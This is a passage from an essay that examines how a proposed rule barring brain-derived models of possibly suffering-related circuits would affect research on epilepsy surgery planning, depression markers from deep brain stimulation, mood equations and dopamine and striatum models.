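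Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, also deleted regions from a whole-brain model. They compared a core of regions that seemed to coordinate activity across seven tasks and rest with regions outside it, and concluded that the core was important for organising the rest of the brain. Their list of regions differs from the exclusion rule's. Some models can partly recover from simulated damage. In one by Vattikonda and colleagues, described in *Whole-Brain Network Models*, inhibitory connections adjust after a simulated stroke and bring firing rates back towards normal.

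### Virtual surgery for epilepsy

About a third of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*). Some of them can have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures start, if doctors can find it. This tissue is often in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala. Seizures that start in the insula are easy to mistake for seizures from the temporal or frontal lobe.

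The Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model developed at Aix-Marseille University, is meant to help find where a patient's seizures start. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* explains how it works. The modellers use one MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions and another to estimate the connections between them. Each region gets a small set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. The modellers then fit the equations to seizures recorded through electrodes in the patient's brain to estimate how prone each region is to starting one. After that, they can try "virtual surgery", deleting a region from the model to see whether the seizures still spread.

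The developers tested the model on records from 53 patients. Its precision was 0.6, which means about six in ten of the regions it picked were also on the doctors' list. Doctors' lists can be wrong, so a disagreement isn't always the model's error. Dollomaja and colleagues therefore built 30 artificial patients from the data of 30 real ones. Researchers can test a method on these artificial patients because they know where the simulated seizures start.

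It is still unclear whether the model helps patients. *Emerging personalized virtual brain models* (2023) reports that a clinical trial expected to enrol 356 people, and *Multimodal artificial intelligence in epilepsy* (2026) still describes the model as in prospective trials.

The exclusion rule would be especially harmful here because removing a barred region could make the model give a wrong answer a high probability. As a simplified example, suppose a seizure must have started in one of three places, and the full model gives the amygdala a probability of 60%, the hippocampus 30% and the tip of the temporal lobe 10%. If the modeller deletes the amygdala and fits the same recordings, the other two keep their 3:1 ratio but must now add up to 100%, so the hippocampus rises to 75% with no new evidence for it. A surgeon who relied on that number might operate on the hippocampus and damage the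 patient's memory without stopping the seizures.

The model uses the same kind of equations for the amygdala as for the visual cortex. In patients, seizures in or near the amygdala often begin with a sudden feeling of terror, but nothing in the equations makes a simulated seizure there more frightening than one in the visual cortex.

### Tracking recovery from depression

Surgeons have tried deep brain stimulation for severe depression that other treatments have not helped. One target is the subcallosal cingulate, a small area below the front of the fibre bundle that joins the two hemispheres. Recovery often takes months and includes bad weeks. Psychiatrists have to guess whether a bad week is a relapse that requires more current or an ordinary reaction to, for example, a poor night's sleep.

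*Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes ten patients who received implants that could both stimulate the cingulate cortex and record from it. After 24 weeks of stimulation, their average score on a standard depression scale had fallen from 22.3 to 7.3. Nine had improved by more than half, and seven were in remission. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the stimulation.

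Six patients provided usable recordings. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish the first four weeks, when five of the patients were still ill, from the last four, when those five were well. When they tested it on each patient in turn after training it on the others, it scored 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. They then reduced the differences it had found to a single number that they could track weekly. Over the whole period, this number agreed with the depression scale in more than 90% of weekly estimates.

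The five patients were always ill first and well later, so the network might have learned to recognise how long ago the operation took place, or how much current the tissue had received, instead of recovery. The sixth patient, whose recordings the researchers had kept out of the training, provides some evidence against this. This patient was well at the start and relapsed after about four months. The marker still followed the change and signalled the relapse five weeks before the depression scale did. This is encouraging, but it is only one patient, and the researchers did the analysis afterwards, when nobody could act on the warning.

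The marker also seems to track something narrower than suffering. In another patient, it indicated recovery well before the depression scale did, and the psychiatrist's notes suggested that the patient's core depression had lifted while their anxiety was getting worse.

The exclusion rule would bar the marker for the same reason it would bar the decoder for chronic pain. It would also bar models that help explain why stimulation works. *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder* followed nine patients who received stimulation at a different site, a fibre bundle further to the side. The researchers modelled how the amygdala, insula and other regions influenced one another, and found widespread changes around the amygdala after a year.

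### Predicting happiness

Other researchers model mood without using brain data at all. In a typical experiment, people choose between a safe reward and a gamble, and every few rounds they rate how happy they are. An equation by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* explains term by term, predicts the rating after round $t$:

$$H(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,RPE_j$$

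$CR$ is a safe reward that the person chose, $EV$ is the average return of a chosen gamble, and $RPE$ is how far the result was above or below that average. The constant $w_0$ is the person's baseline mood, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less.

Suppose someone's baseline is 60 out of 100, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 1, and $w_3$ is 2. A coin toss for £10 or nothing has an average return of £5. Winning raises the rating to 60 + 5 + 10 = 75, while losing lowers it to 60 + 5 − 10 = 55. A guaranteed £10 would raise it only to 70, because it brings no pleasant surprise. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, the average in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, the winner's rating drops to 66 after one uneventful round and to about 62 after two.

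The equation captures a real pattern, but people's moods also depend on things it leaves out. A simpler version that used only past rewards explained about 26% of the variation in ratings in that experiment. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that people were less happy on average when they and a partner received unequal amounts, even if they got more than the partner.

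Researchers also disagree about which events affect mood. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* compared several versions of the equation in a task where people had to learn which option was more likely to win. The best version based on the chance of winning and the surprise of the result explained about 60% of the variation in mood. A similar version that also included the size of the reward explained less than half. But a version that used only wins and losses did about as well as the best one, so the evidence that reward size hardly mattered is stronger than the evidence that learning mattered.

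Like the placebo equation, these equations need only people's ratings, so the exclusion rule doesn't apply to them. The rule would also allow the simulated agents in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, which have a state called happiness that depends on how well they are doing. The paper uses these agents to study how evolution might shape the influence of recent and long-term outcomes on happiness. The rule would, however, bar a program that scores cingulate recordings.

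The rule would affect research into how the brain produces these moods. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* examined whether people's happiness depends on their responsibility for a partner's result as well as on the result itself. Under the rule, researchers could still fit an equation for guilt to people's ratings, but they could not model what the insula contributes to it.

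### Dopamine and the striatum

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the prediction error in the learning equation. Many of them send signals to the striatum, a group of structures deep in each hemisphere that includes the nucleus accumbens, the caudate and the putamen. The exclusion rule does not name the dopamine neurons or the striatum.

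On a narrow reading, the rule bars only the circuits on its list, so anyone may model these reward circuits. On a wide reading, it allows only sensory and motor regions. The table compares the two readings.

| Research | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Epileptic Patient | Barred unless the modeller deletes the listed regions | Barred |
| Cingulate marker of depression | Barred | Barred |
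| Models of dopamine neurons or the nucleus accumbens | Allowed | Barred |
| Models of the hippocampus and memory | Allowed | Barred |
| Happiness equations fitted only to ratings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Models of visual cortex | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speech and movement prostheses that use motor cortex | Allowed | Allowed |

The narrow reading excludes circuits that could have a negative valence. Dopamine dips when an expected reward doesn't arrive, which looks a little like disappointment, but dopamine may have less to do with how good or bad things feel than with how much an animal wants them. In 1998 Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still responded to sugar with the facial movements rats make when they like it, although such rats hardly seek food. A defender of the wide reading could reply that wanting something and never getting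 it is also a form of suffering.

The wide reading is hard to apply to the striatum because part of it is a motor region. The putamen helps control movement, and Parkinson's disease kills the dopamine neurons that supply it. If "motor region" includes the putamen, the rule would allow models of Parkinson's disease and some of the same kind of reward signal it was meant to exclude. If not, the rule would stop research on one of the most common movement disorders. Adding the whole striatum to the list of barred regions, without adopting the wide reading, would raise the number of regions deleted from the 82-region atlas from 12 to 18.

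The narrow reading would mainly block research on epilepsy and depression. The wide reading would also block models of addiction, memory loss and the loss of pleasure that many depressed people describe. Surgeons sometimes treat depression by stimulating the area around the nucleus accumbens, the subject of *Linking connectivity of deep brain stimulation of nucleus accumbens area* (Leserri, Segura-Amil and colleagues, 2023). The narrow reading would let researchers model the accumbens but not its exchanges with the amygdala or the cingulate, while the wide reading would rule out both. The wide reading would also rule out all whole-brain models, since most of the cortex is neither strictly sensory nor strictly motor.

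Both readings would still allow a lot of useful work. Laboratories could keep building digital twins of the visual cortex, and engineers could use models of hearing and sight to improve implants for deaf and blind people. Speech prostheses for people with paralysis typically record from the motor areas that control the lips, tongue and throat, and translate the activity into words. Prostheses that move a cursor or a robotic arm mostly use motor cortex too. Some experimental ones record from the posterior parietal cortex, where the brain plans reaching movements, and a strict version of the wide reading might rule those out.

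### Recording without modelling

A defender of the exclusion rule can point out that it restricts only models, so doctors could still compare what implanted electrodes record with how their patients feel. Two projects on the subcallosal cingulate, for example, do not need a simulated brain. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes one that records from the region twice a day and collects patients' own mood reports and video diaries. *Whole brain network effects of subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation* used PET scans to follow 22 patients through surgery and six months of stimulation. Activity in one large network fell after surgery and later rose in the patients who got better.

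This reply works well for the depression marker. In all five patients who recovered in the usual way, the strength of one brain rhythm in the left cingulate was below its starting level in the first month of stimulation and above it in the last. A psychiatrist could measure that rhythm directly. This would probably be less accurate than the marker, which combines many such measurements, but it would keep some of the benefit.

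The boundary between measuring and modelling is hard to draw, though. The PET study used a statistical model to separate changes over time from differences between patients, and the model's parameters came from brain scans. Under a literal definition, it would count as a brain-derived model and be barred whenever it included a barred region. A workable rule would have to state that it bars only models that run forward in time and generate their own activity.

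Even then, researchers would miss things that correlations alone don't reveal. During one period of the study of nine depressed patients, they received real stimulation some of the time and a sham for the rest. Simple correlations between regions showed no difference between the two, but the model of how the regions influence one another showed a difference centred on the insula. With so few patients, this result may not hold up.

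The reply is weakest for epilepsy. Doctors already study the recordings by eye, and the virtual patient is meant to predict the result of an operation before it is performed. Surgeons can't remove someone's amygdala as a test, because the removal can't be undone. An exemption for small models, like the one that would allow most pain research, could cover the virtual patient if size meant the number of equations. It would not if size meant the number of connected regions, because the model needs nearly all of them to show where a seizure will spread.
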